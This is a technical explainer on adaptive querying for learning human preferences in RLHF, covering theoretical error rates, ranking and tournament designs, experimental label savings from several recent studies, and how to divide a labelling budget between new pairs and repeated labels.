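Adaptive querying can change the exponent when labels are reliable near the point where people switch from preferring one answer to preferring the other. Suppose one answer cites a source and the other is more detailed by an amount x between 0 and 1. People prefer the answer with the source when x is below some threshold θ and the more detailed answer when x is above it, and their labels are never wrong.

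An adaptive method can first ask about x = ½, then about the middle of whichever half must contain θ, and so on. After n answers, the middle of the remaining interval is within 2^(−(n+1)) of θ. With 20 answers, the error is below one in two million. With 20 random values of x, the average error is about 0.025, because θ could lie anywhere between the two nearest values. Spacing the 20 values evenly halves the average error to about 0.012. Both passive methods have an error of order 1/n, while the adaptive method's error falls exponentially with n.

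Adaptive querying can reach this speed even when some answers are wrong. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* describes a method for people who make mistakes at a constant rate, however close x is to θ. The method keeps a probability distribution over θ and always asks about its median. If people answer correctly 80% of the time and the first answer, at x = ½, indicates that θ is lower, the method multiplies the density below ½ by 1.6 and the density above it by 0.4. It then asks about the new median, 0.31.

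For a variant that restricts queries to a grid, the expected error after n labels is at most √2·e^(−nc²/2), where c is the amount by which the chance of a correct answer exceeds ½. With c = 0.3, about 160 labels guarantee an expected error below 0.001.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, though, people's error rate rises toward 50% as x approaches θ, because the two answers become nearly tied. An adaptive method therefore gets less reliable labels as it nears the threshold, and it loses the exponential speed.

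### When the choice curve is unknown

Suppose the chance that a person chooses the more detailed answer passes smoothly through 50% at θ, but developers don't know the shape of this curve. Castro and Nowak measure error by excess classification risk, the shortfall in accuracy on new human labels discussed earlier. They prove that if the curve is roughly straight where it crosses 50%, no method can guarantee that this risk falls faster than n^(−2/3) with random queries or n^(−1) with adaptive ones. They also prove that known methods achieve these rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the adaptive case.

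The two exponents differ because an adaptive method can place more of its labels near the threshold than random querying does. Telling whether the threshold is at θ or a distance t away requires labels from near that gap, where the choice probability differs from 50% by about t and each label provides about t² units of information. An adaptive method can place all n labels there, so it can locate the threshold to within t once n·t² is about 1, which gives t ≈ n^(−½). Only a share t of random queries falls there, so random querying needs n·t·t² to be about 1, which gives t ≈ n^(−⅓). The risk is proportional to the square of this error, like the accuracy shortfall in the linear theory, so it shrinks roughly as n^(−1) with adaptive querying and n^(−⅔) with random querying.

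If developers know the curve's shape but not its position, random queries also give a rate of n^(−1). Labels far from the threshold are useful in this case because developers can work out where the curve crosses 50% from its height at any other point. When developers don't know the shape, adaptive querying makes up for this by choosing comparisons near the threshold, where the shape doesn't matter.

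The size of the advantage depends on how quickly the choice probability leaves 50%. Suppose it does so in proportion to the distance from θ raised to a power q. (Castro and Nowak's κ equals q + 1.)

| Choice probability near the threshold | q | Exponent, random queries | Exponent, adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps past 50% | 0 | 1 | Exponential decrease |
| Rises steeply, like a square root | ½ | 3/4 | 3/2 |
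| Crosses in a straight line | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Flattens, like a square | 2 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| Is almost flat | very large | near ½ | near ½ |

If annotators stop noticing the difference as two answers become similar, the curve flattens and most of the advantage disappears.

Castro and Nowak's earlier paper, *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, simulated the straight-line case 1,000 times with random thresholds. On logarithmic axes, the risk fell with a slope of −1 for adaptive queries and −2/3 for random ones, as the theory predicts. Because the simulated curve was exactly straight, a passive method designed for a straight line could have matched the adaptive exponent.

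### How much ignorance the advantage requires

An unknown link function alone doesn't produce this gap. If the same link function applies to every pair, the first answer's chances of winning at reward differences of z and −z add up to 1. If reward also changes linearly with x, the choice curve is therefore symmetric around θ. A developer with random labels can then estimate θ without knowing the link function, by sliding a wide window along x until exactly half the labels inside it favour detail and taking the window's centre. This estimate uses a fixed share of all the labels, so its error falls as n^(−½) and the risk as n^(−1).

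The gap exists only if the choice curve can have a different shape on each side of the threshold. The shapes may differ because extra detail has diminishing returns, attention varies from pair to pair, or groups of annotators switch at different points. In that case, adaptive querying also reduces the error from fitting the wrong model. Suppose θ is 0.5, and the chance of choosing detail rises from 0% at x = 0 to 50% at θ, but only to 60% at x = 1. A straight line fitted to unlimited random labels crosses 50% at 0.67. If all the queries are within 0.03 of θ, the same fit is off by only 0.01.

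The case for adaptive querying is thus stronger when developers know less about the feedback distribution, provided people can still judge pairs near the threshold. Adaptive querying quickly finds the point where the majority preference changes. This may not be the point where the true rewards are equal if people favour one kind of answer by default, or if strong minority preferences count.

Adaptive querying has a smaller advantage when the choice curve is smooth. Castro and Nowak don't treat smooth curves separately, but a standard calculation applies. A passive method can average labels over a window of width h around the threshold, which leaves a random error of about 1/√(nh). If the curve has s bounded derivatives, a polynomial fitted inside the window has a bias of about h^s. Choosing h to balance the two errors gives a risk of order n^(−2s/(2s+1)). The exponent is ⅔ for s = 1, ⅘ for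 s = 2 and 8/9 for s = 4, while the exponent for adaptive querying stays at 1. Reducing the risk a hundredfold takes 1,000, 316 or 178 times as many random labels, compared with 100 times as many adaptive ones.

With several features, the threshold becomes a surface where people are evenly split, and both exponents fall. If the choice curve crosses 50% in a straight line, Castro and Nowak's exponents are 2/(3 + ρ) for random queries and 2/(2 + ρ) for adaptive ones, where ρ is the number of features minus one, divided by the smoothness of the surface. For ten features and a smoothness of 2, these are 0.27 and 0.31. At those rates, reducing risk a hundredfold takes about 32 million times as many random labels or 3.2 million times as many adaptive ones, which makes both methods impractical. The relative advantage of adaptive querying still grows tenfold, as it does with one feature.

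Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, prove more generally that active learning needs asymptotically fewer labels than passive learning in the worst case. Their result holds for any class of prediction rules with limited complexity (finite VC dimension), under a standard condition on how often labels are close to coin flips. This includes rules that order pairs by a weighted sum of features. The result is compatible with the unchanged exponent under the Bradley-Terry model, because the worst case here includes choice probabilities that no logistic curve would produce.

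The better exponent is harder to reach in practice. Castro and Nowak's algorithm for noise that grows near the threshold needs to know how steeply the choice curve crosses 50%, and a wrong value can slow its convergence. They also point out that many practical methods do well with few labels but later do worse than random querying, apparently because the first few answers misdirect later queries.

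### Ranking many items

How much adaptive querying helps depends heavily on the assumptions, as sorting a long list shows. With noiseless answers and no features, an ordinary sorting algorithm needs at most about 9,000 adaptive comparisons to order 1,000 items, while random comparisons need almost all of the 499,500 possible pairs. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking, so the random sample must include all 999 neighbouring pairs. A random 99% of the possible pairs does so less than 0.01% of the time.

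When items share features, an adaptive method needs far fewer comparisons still. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) assume that each item is a point in a d-dimensional space and that people prefer items closer to some ideal point. Only about N^(2d) orders of N items are then possible. With five dimensions and 1,000 items, 100 yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish all of these orders. Jamieson and Nowak show that an adaptive method needs a number of comparisons proportional to d·log N on average, while random querying still needs almost all the pairs.

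Assuming a particular link function helps far less. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2019) rank items by their chance of beating a random opponent in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and When Parametric Assumptions Do Not Help*. Their adaptive method counts wins and stops comparing an item once its position is clear. It assumes no link function, yet it needs the optimal number of comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. They prove that even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, exploiting it can save at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no comparison has a nearly certain outcome.

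Estimating an average win rate differs from the threshold problem, where knowing the curve improved the exponent for random queries. Every comparison with a random opponent measures the win rate directly, so there is no curve to fit. Two items that win 55% and 50% of their comparisons need about 800 comparisons each before the difference is twice its standard error. A win-counting method can save labels by stopping early on items whose positions are clear, but it still needs about this many comparisons to separate items as close as these two.

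### Finding the best answer

Selecting one very good answer doesn't require a full ranking. The √log M law of Aouad and colleagues applies to M pairs chosen in advance, and most comparisons in their round robin involve answers that have already lost. A knockout tournament drops an answer as soon as it loses, so M comparisons find the best of M + 1 answers.

This calculation is not in their paper, but it uses the same assumptions as the earlier round-robin table, including noiseless labels and normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. To leading order, the reward of the best of N answers is σ√(2·log N) above the mean.

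| Design with 300,000 comparisons | Answers entered | Gain to leading order | More exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 774 | 3.6σ | 3.2σ |
| Knockout | 300,001 | 5.0σ | 4.6σ |

The knockout changes the constant factor but not the form of the law. As the number of comparisons M grows, its gain approaches √2 times that of the round robin. The ceiling of about 5.2σ still applies to adaptive querying, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and each is an independent draw when it first appears, even if earlier labels determine which pairs come next.

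The difference is much larger when measured in labels. A knockout needs 773 comparisons to match the 3.2σ gain that a round robin gets from about 299,000. A round robin would need 45 billion to match the knockout's 4.6σ. Finding the best of N answers takes about N²/2 comparisons in a round robin and about N in a knockout, so adaptive querying reduces the exponent on N from 2 to 1. Reward grows so slowly with the number of candidates that a constant factor in reward corresponds to a huge factor in labels.

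A knockout among 300,001 answers also takes only 19 rounds, and annotators can label the matches within each round in parallel. Noise matters most near the end, when the remaining answers are all good and a single label may eliminate the better one. But the last ten rounds of a full bracket contain only 1,023 matches, so asking 20 people about each instead of one would add about 19,000 labels, or 6% of the budget.

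A knockout has less of an advantage over a round robin when the same answers have to serve many prompts. A round robin ranks all the answers, so a policy can return the highest-ranked one that is relevant to each new prompt. A knockout mainly identifies one winner, which may be irrelevant to most prompts. Developers who train a reward model usually have only a few answers per prompt, so a knockout for each prompt would end after two or three rounds. Any larger reduction in the number of comparisons then has to come from choosing comparisons that also improve the reward model's predictions on other prompts.

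## How many labels has adaptive querying saved in experiments?

In experiments, adaptive querying has saved anywhere from none of the labels to more than nine tenths of them. The largest savings came from experiments in which another model supplied the labels. With labels from people, adaptive querying consistently outperformed random querying in one study of language models but showed no advantage in a study of simulated robots.

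### Ten times fewer labels with a simulated annotator

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. The Google DeepMind team started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no training on comparisons. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied the labels in place of a human annotator. It scored both answers and sampled its choice with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels contained noise.

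The team had 200,000 training prompts, covering writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other tasks, and used each for at most one comparison. They measured success by the win rate, the average probability that the simulated annotator prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's answer on 1,000 new prompts. They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects every comparison on answers from the starting policy, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
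- Periodic RLHF does the same in rounds of 25,600 comparisons. Each round uses answers from the latest policy, and the team then retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 comparisons. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the annotator compares two of them picked at random.
- Information-directed exploration also updates both models after every 64 comparisons, but it picks the two answers whose comparison it expects to be most informative.

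With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

The algorithm uses an ensemble, a set of models that make separate predictions, to estimate which comparisons are informative. Each of its 100 members adds the output of a small network trained on the labels to the output of a small random network that never changes. Training makes the members' predictions agree on answers similar to those already compared, but their predictions still differ on unfamiliar answers because of the random networks. All members share the same underlying large language model, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

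Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, every member predicts the probability that the first answer wins, and the algorithm queries the pair whose predictions vary most. The variance is 0.2025 if half the members predict 95% and half predict 5%, but only 0.0004 if the halves predict 52% and 48%. It is zero for two identical answers. The rule therefore avoids the useless questions that volume removal, the older method from robotics, was prone to choosing.

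One prompt in the study asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The pair of answers whose prediction varies least is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labeling it would reveal almost nothing. The pair whose prediction varies most is "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning.

### How much of the saving comes from choosing the pairs

Online RLHF and information-directed exploration differ mainly in how they pick two answers out of 16, so comparing them isolates the effect of query choice. Their output layers also differ slightly, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex layer did not help the other algorithms. The plotted win rates show gains both from moving online and from the choice of pairs. The tenfold saving combines these two gains, and Asghari and colleagues report no separate figure for either.

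Online RLHF differs from offline RLHF in how it trains the policy, as well as in its labels. Offline RLHF trains the policy on random pairs of its own answers. Online RLHF also trains it on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16, including answers to extra prompts that nobody labels. It adds a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to the signal that determines how much the policy learns to favour an answer. Without the nudge, the win rate of online training collapsed after some number of batches. Part of the saving may therefore come from training the policy better on the available labels, which a developer could try without adaptive querying.

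The simulated annotator makes the task easier in two ways. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the fitted reward models assume, and it has one fixed set of preferences. The same annotator also grades the result, so any differences between its preferences and people's would not show up in the win rate. Asghari and colleagues used an annotator much larger than the policy so that its choices would be complex, as human choices may be, but a larger annotator does not reproduce human inattention or disagreement.

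Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and each round can't start until the previous labels are in. A simulated annotator answers immediately, but with people, developers would need to keep annotators available throughout training or use larger batches. With offline RLHF, they can collect all 200,000 labels in parallel.

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a much narrower range of prompts. That work includes *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), in which Dwaracherla and colleagues found that uncertainty-guided queries can significantly improve a reward model. They kept the language model fixed, so the answers available for comparison did not improve as they collected more labels.

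### The projection to a billion labels

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would need 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. The projection comes from fitting the win rate of each algorithm with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The policy wins half its comparisons with the starting model at n = a, and the share it loses then falls as a power of n with exponent b.

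If two algorithms have equal win rates, the number of offline labels is proportional to the number of adaptive labels raised to the power r, where r is the adaptive exponent divided by the offline one. Going from 20,000 to 1 million adaptive labels is a factor of 50. The matching offline number goes from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000. Hence

r = log 5,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.2.

The projected saving is very sensitive to this ratio. The table starts from the measured match between 20,000 and 200,000 labels and varies r.

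| Ratio of exponents, r | Offline labels that match 1 million adaptive ones | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
| 2 | 500 million | 500 times |
| 2.2 | about 1 billion | about 1,000 times |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 times |

The experiment could not collect more than 200,000 comparisons, because it had only that many training prompts. One million labels is at least five times that number, and 1 billion is at least 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100%. If the starting model's answers to a tenth of the prompts can't be improved, for example because they are correct one-word answers, a trained policy can at best reach a 50% win rate on those prompts, and its overall win rate can't exceed 95%. Both curves would then level off below 100%, which the formula doesn't account for.

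A ratio above 1 is compatible with the theory that adaptive querying changes only the constant factor when people follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward has a fixed number of weights. That theory concerns the error in the reward, while this exponent describes the win rate of a trained policy. Offline RLHF also compares only answers from the starting policy, and these answers may become less useful as the trained policy moves away from them. Online sampling could therefore make lost comparisons fall faster even if the choice of pairs improved only the constant.

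### Can lost comparisons follow a power law if reward grows as √log M?

Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, the gain in true reward from M comparisons grows as √log M, slower than any power of M. This can still be consistent with a power law for lost comparisons, depending on how reward differences affect choices. The calculation below is not in either paper.

Suppose the trained policy's answers are better than the starting model's by g = c·√log M on every prompt. If the annotator's choice contains normal noise with standard deviation s, the trained policy loses when the noise exceeds g. Apart from a factor that changes slowly, the share of lost comparisons is then

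e^(−g²/(2s²)) = M^(−c²/(2s²)).

This is a power law, because squaring the gain removes the square root.

If choices follow the logistic curve instead, the lost share is about

e^(−g) = e^(−c·√log M),

which falls more slowly than any power of M. The simulated annotator makes logistic choices, so with the same gain on every prompt, the fitted formula would eventually be too optimistic. In practice, the gain varies between prompts. If it varies normally with standard deviation s, in Bradley-Terry units, the lost share behaves roughly as it does with normal noise while the average gain is below about s². Beyond that point, the slower logistic decline takes over.

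No experiment of this size could distinguish the two cases. Suppose the policy loses 25% of comparisons after 10,000 labels. With normal noise, its loss rate falls to 20.4% at 1 million labels and 17.0% at 100 million. With logistic choices and no spread, it falls to 20.7% and 17.5%. The two cases therefore differ by only 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, and the sampling error of a win rate measured on 1,000 evaluation prompts could easily be larger.

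The projected thousandfold saving doesn't require adaptive querying to change the form of the √log M law. With normal noise, the exponent of the lost share is proportional to c², so an exponent 2.2 times as large requires reward gains only √2.2, or about 1.5, times as large for the same number of labels. The knockout tournament in the previous section had a similar advantage over the round robin, with gains approaching √2 times as large, although neither design closely resembles this experiment.

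### One sixth of the labels for fine-tuning, two thirds for reward models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing which pairs of answers to compare. The team had 30 open language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. An ensemble predicted each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the rule being tested picked two answers to each prompt. A language model then scored both on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average score became the preferred one. The team updated the ensemble after each batch of prompts.

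They then used the collected comparisons to train new reward models and policies, each with 8 billion parameters. The policies were trained directly on the comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO), without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model for eight of the rules, in percentage points. The policy score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model score is accuracy on RewardBench 2.

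| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Cautious best answer and its strongest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Likely best and likely worst answer (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
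| Largest plausible gap in reward (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst answer according to the judge (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Answer of a large model and of a small one (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The team counts a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for the policy or 2 points for the reward model. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules they propose, beat random pairs on both measures. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones, and the paper bases its claim of one sixth of the labels on this result. Reward models improved more gradually. They needed about 40,000 comparisons to match reward models trained on the full dataset without active selection, which saved only a third of the labels.

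DeltaQwen uses no labels. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and treats the larger model's answer as better. It still produced the best policy in the table. Much of the improvement in fine-tuning therefore seems to come from showing the policy a good answer next to a bad one, and a developer can sometimes do that without learning anything new about people's preferences. The same data produced a poor reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in answers from only two models.

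Adaptive querying saves on labels but not on other costs. With 30 answers per prompt, 5,000 to 10,000 chosen comparisons require 150,000 to 300,000 generated answers, while 60,000 random comparisons require 120,000. The tradeoff is worthwhile if medical experts provide the labels, but less so if a cheap model does. Melikidze and colleagues list choosing which models to ask for answers as a priority for later work.

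More than half of the policy improvement from using DRTS instead of random pairs comes from AlpacaEval 2, and much less comes from school mathematics and instruction following. DRTS and DeltaUCB also have an advantage on other sets of up to 272,000 prompts. But on the prompts from Skywork's preference dataset, reward models were better when trained on the original comparisons, which the dataset's developers curated for reward modelling, than on the actively chosen ones.

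### Why some methods seek large gaps and others near-ties

DeltaUCB and the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun both favour pairs with uncertain rewards, but they treat the estimated gap in opposite ways. Apart from how each calculates uncertainty, DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest

uncertainty + estimated gap,

while Zhao and Jun's rule picks the one with the largest

uncertainty − estimated gap.

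The two pairs in the earlier example have estimated differences of 3 ± 2 and 0.2 ± 0.5. DeltaUCB gives them values of 5 and 0.7 and selects the first for labeling, while Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second.

Which pairs are best to label depends on what developers train with the labels. In DPO, a label pushes the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. With a true reward difference of 0.5, annotators choose the worse answer 38% of the time, which pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the chosen answer is better by only 0.12 on average. With a difference of 3, they choose the worse answer 5% of the time, and the chosen answer is better by 2.7 on average, about 22 times as much. The policy can learn from such a pair even if a reward model could already predict the label.

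This explains why double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse than random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback. Their developers designed them to find the best answer while avoiding bad ones, and Melikidze and colleagues confirm that they do. But they often compare two strong answers, which provides a weak signal for training another model. A form of double Thompson sampling helped in Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 study of reward models, so a rule that helps in one procedure can hurt in another.

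Pairs with a large gap in quality can also help a reward model. Their labels are predictable, but their features often differ greatly, which may more than compensate. The benefit was smaller for reward models than for fine-tuning, though, and random pairs did well. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for reward models than a gap in quality.

Filtering a dataset by the predicted gap has the same trade-off. Dropping pairs with small gaps removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the comparisons that show how people weigh competing qualities, such as detail and sources. Filtering suits a developer who wants to fine-tune a policy on clear examples better than one who needs a reward model to rank good answers.

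Zhao and Jun tested their rule on the second task, putting pairs in order, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. They computed features with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, kept them fixed, and fitted only a weighted sum of them. Each algorithm requested labels for 50 pairs per round, and results were averaged over 50 runs with different random splits into training and test data. The competing methods were random querying, the adaptive rule of Das and colleagues, D-optimal design, a rule that selects the first sufficiently uncertain pair it finds, and uncertainty sampling, which selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap.

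Their rule consistently gave higher accuracy on the test labels than the other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to their rule. Both patterns fit the reasoning behind the rule. Early on, the estimated gaps are unreliable, so broad coverage helps most. Once the estimates are good, most of the remaining mistakes are on near-ties. The results are accuracy curves, with no overall figure for the number of labels saved.

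In this test, Zhao and Jun used human labels already recorded in the dataset, which has only one label per pair. Asking again about a near-tie would return the same answer. The theory relies on repeated labels to settle near-ties, so this test can't show how well that works with people. The test also keeps the language model's features fixed, so it doesn't measure how query choice affects a reward model that learns new ones.

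### When active querying was no better than random

In an early experiment with language models, adaptive querying did not outperform random querying. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble of reward models and queried the pairs on which it was uncertain. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, perhaps because every member started from the same pretrained model and ended up similar to the rest. Asghari and colleagues also share one pretrained model between all members, but they use fixed random networks to keep the members different.

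*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty, using small neural networks and simulated control tasks such as walking, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. Each comparison was between two short sequences of movement. After 8 initial labels, every method could make 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. In the main experiments, a simulated annotator with a known reward gave the labels and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong.

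The table compares active and random querying when both used the same method to learn from labels. The measure summarises how well the reward model predicted new labels over the whole run, and a positive difference means active querying did better.

| How the method represents uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Normal approximation around the best fit (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
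| Random sampling of plausible final layers | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter on 200 combinations of parameters | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active querying helped the ensemble most, but the Kalman filter, Zhou and Biyik's own proposal, performed better. The filter updates a normal distribution over the parameters after each label. When both methods used active querying, the filter scored 0.05 higher. These differences imply that the filter with random queries would still score about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active queries. Switching from the ensemble to the filter while keeping random queries would have raised the score by about 0.16, compared with 0.12 from keeping the ensemble and choosing queries actively. A large saving over random querying may therefore partly reflect the model's poor use of its random labels.

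Zhou and Biyik then repeated the comparison with labels that earlier researchers had crowdsourced from people. No active method outperformed its random counterpart, but none of the methods predicted these labels well with either active or random queries. If a reward model learns little from any comparison, no selection rule can show much of an advantage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these methods work poorly with crowd labels than that the choice of query is unimportant. It also used only 5 runs per task, compared with 12 in the main experiments, and networks far smaller than a language model.

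### Poor estimates of uncertainty

An adaptive method chooses bad comparisons if it is confident where it is wrong. In a smaller test by Zhou and Biyik, dropout with five samples reached an average log-likelihood of −0.77 on new labels. Predicting 50% for every pair would have scored −0.69, so the model was confidently wrong often enough to do worse than guessing. An ensemble of 5 networks scored −0.52, and one of 100 scored −0.31. A larger ensemble can predict better and represent uncertainty in more detail, but training separate networks takes a lot of computation, so the methods for language models use small output networks on a shared base.

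The selection rule matters as well as the uncertainty estimate. With information gain, active querying did about as well as random querying or better for every method in the main experiments. When Zhou and Biyik chose queries by disagreement or entropy instead, active querying no longer helped the two methods that learned best. Entropy is highest when the predicted probability is near 50%, whether the model has too little data or people are evenly divided.

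Their measure of disagreement can also be high for near-ties, because it uses only which option each model predicts will win, not the predicted probability. If half the models give an option a 51% chance of winning and half give it 49%, the measure is at its maximum, although every model expects a near-tie. The rule Asghari and colleagues use would give this pair a variance of only 0.0001. Two methods that both query "where the ensemble disagrees" can therefore select very different comparisons, so a failure of one is weak evidence against the other.

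### Labels from people who disagree

Zhou and Biyik suspect that mixed preferences caused the poor results with crowd labels. They designed their filter for one annotator, and it represents uncertainty with a single-peaked distribution, which cannot capture two groups with opposite tastes.

Disagreement among annotators can also remove the advantage of choosing queries, because each label then provides less information. In the earlier comparison of query rules, the best query had an expected information gain of 0.71 bits, with a single annotator who would pick the first answer with a probability of either 95% or 5%. Now suppose the label comes from a random member of a crowd in which 60% prefer one of the answers, and the developer wants to know which answer the majority prefers. That label provides only 0.03 bits, about a twenty-fifth as much.

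A method that assumes a single annotator would still rate this query at 0.71 bits and might choose it over pairs on which the crowd agrees. Random querying would also include contested pairs, but it would not favor them. In the experiments by Asghari and colleagues and by Melikidze and colleagues, one model gave all the labels, so this problem could not arise. Neither experiment asked people to label its chosen queries, and people might also find unusual pairs harder to judge than random ones.

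### Reusing the labels for another model

Developers often keep comparisons for years and train several generations of models on them. A comparison selected because it was informative for one model may be less useful for the next. ActiveUltraFeedback is somewhat reassuring because the benefits of DRTS and DeltaUCB carried over to reward models and policies that were separate from the ensemble that chose the pairs. Both rules were also among the best when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO and SimPO, two other methods of training directly on comparisons.

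DeltaQwen's data did not transfer as well to other training methods. They produced the best policy with DPO but much worse ones with IPO and SimPO. Random pairs did remarkably well with IPO and SimPO, but only when the dataset was large. A label saving measured with one training method may therefore not apply to another.

In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the reward model chose the comparisons it learned from while the policy was also changing. The resulting policy matched an offline policy with a tenth of the labels, but the smaller dataset may lack information that the larger one contains. Suppose one comparison in a hundred involves a quality that the reward model can't detect, such as whether a citation is real, and that the model selects these comparisons at the same rate as others. A random dataset of 200,000 labels would include about 2,000 of them, and an adaptive dataset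 of 20,000 would include about 200. If a later model could detect the quality, its estimate of the quality's importance would have a standard error about three times as large with the smaller dataset.

If people don't choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the mix of pairs also affects which reward function the next model converges to, as the earlier examples with three answers showed. Training a new model on pairs that an old model was uncertain about can then produce a different ranking than training on random pairs would. Testing the new model on held-out pairs from the same dataset would not reveal this, because those pairs have the same unusual mix. Developers who reuse adaptively chosen comparisons therefore need a separate test set of randomly drawn pairs.

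## How should a labelling budget be divided?

With a fixed budget, a developer should usually collect one label per pair, from many people. The developer still needs to repeat a small share of labels to measure noise and disagreement. When labels differ in price or noise, a square-root rule gives the best split. It is harder to decide which annotators to ask, how many answers to sample for each pair, and when to pay for a larger model instead, because these choices depend on assumptions that the developer has to check.

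### New pairs or repeated labels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer an answer that cites a source to one that doesn't. The pairs also differ in other ways, so the share of people who choose the sourced answer varies from pair to pair, with variance τ². Within a pair, a single label has an average variance of v. With n labels and k labels per pair, there are n/k pairs, and the variance of the estimate is

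(τ² + v/k)/(n/k) = (kτ² + v)/n.

The variance is smallest with one label per pair (k = 1). If τ² = 0.10 and v = 0.15, collecting three labels per pair instead of one raises the variance from 0.25/n to 0.45/n, so reaching the same precision takes 80% more labels.

The optimal designs described earlier may put hundreds of labels on one pair. They assume that the features explain the reward exactly, so τ² is zero and k doesn't matter. If the features don't fully explain the reward, spreading those labels over many pairs whose features differ in the same direction is safer.

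The formula also leaves out the cost of new pairs. If a new pair costs as much as c labels, two labels per pair are better than one when c exceeds 2τ²/v, which is 1.33 here. Language models generate answers cheaply, so this cost matters mainly when experts have to write the prompts.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for test sets. With a large enough budget, labelling each item once is the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. A numerical search over more than four billion parameter settings supported this for smaller budgets. The result can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if majority voting systematically helps the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive.

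When labels are used to find which of two reward models is more accurate, labelling more pairs once works better than labelling fewer pairs three times. If each label is correct with probability q, taking the majority vote of three labels multiplies the signal from each pair by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many pairs improves the ratio of signal to noise by √3, or about 1.73. Suppose two reward models are right on 73% and 70% of pairs, their errors are independent, and 75% of labels are correct. The better model scores higher about 90% of the time with 3,000 labels on separate pairs, but only 85% of the time with three labels on each of 1,000 pairs.

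The evidence on training data is more mixed. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, simulated annotators who were right 75% of the time. With 500 labels, logistic regression did best when each item was labelled once, while decision trees, which fit noise more easily, did better with repeated labels. Single labels overtook repeated ones for decision trees too at around 60,000 labels. Logistic regression benefited more from repeats when it had more features, so repeats might help a small project that fits thousands of weights. For language models, *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared 12,000 items labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times. Dorner and Hardt cite it as evidence that single labels work better when the noise is realistic.

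Developers who have several labels for the same comparison should usually train on each label separately instead of taking a majority vote. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a majority of three people will prefer it 78% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the majority votes would then give a reward difference of 1.29 instead of the 0.85 that corresponds to 70%.

### Why some repeats are still necessary

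With one label per pair, a developer can estimate only the sum τ² + v, not how much of the variation comes from differences between pairs (τ²) and how much from people disagreeing about the same pair (v). A second label from another person lets the developer estimate v separately, because two people disagree on a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the label variance. If 500 pairs have two labels each and the labels disagree on 30% of them, the estimate of v is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.01, which is precise enough for planning.

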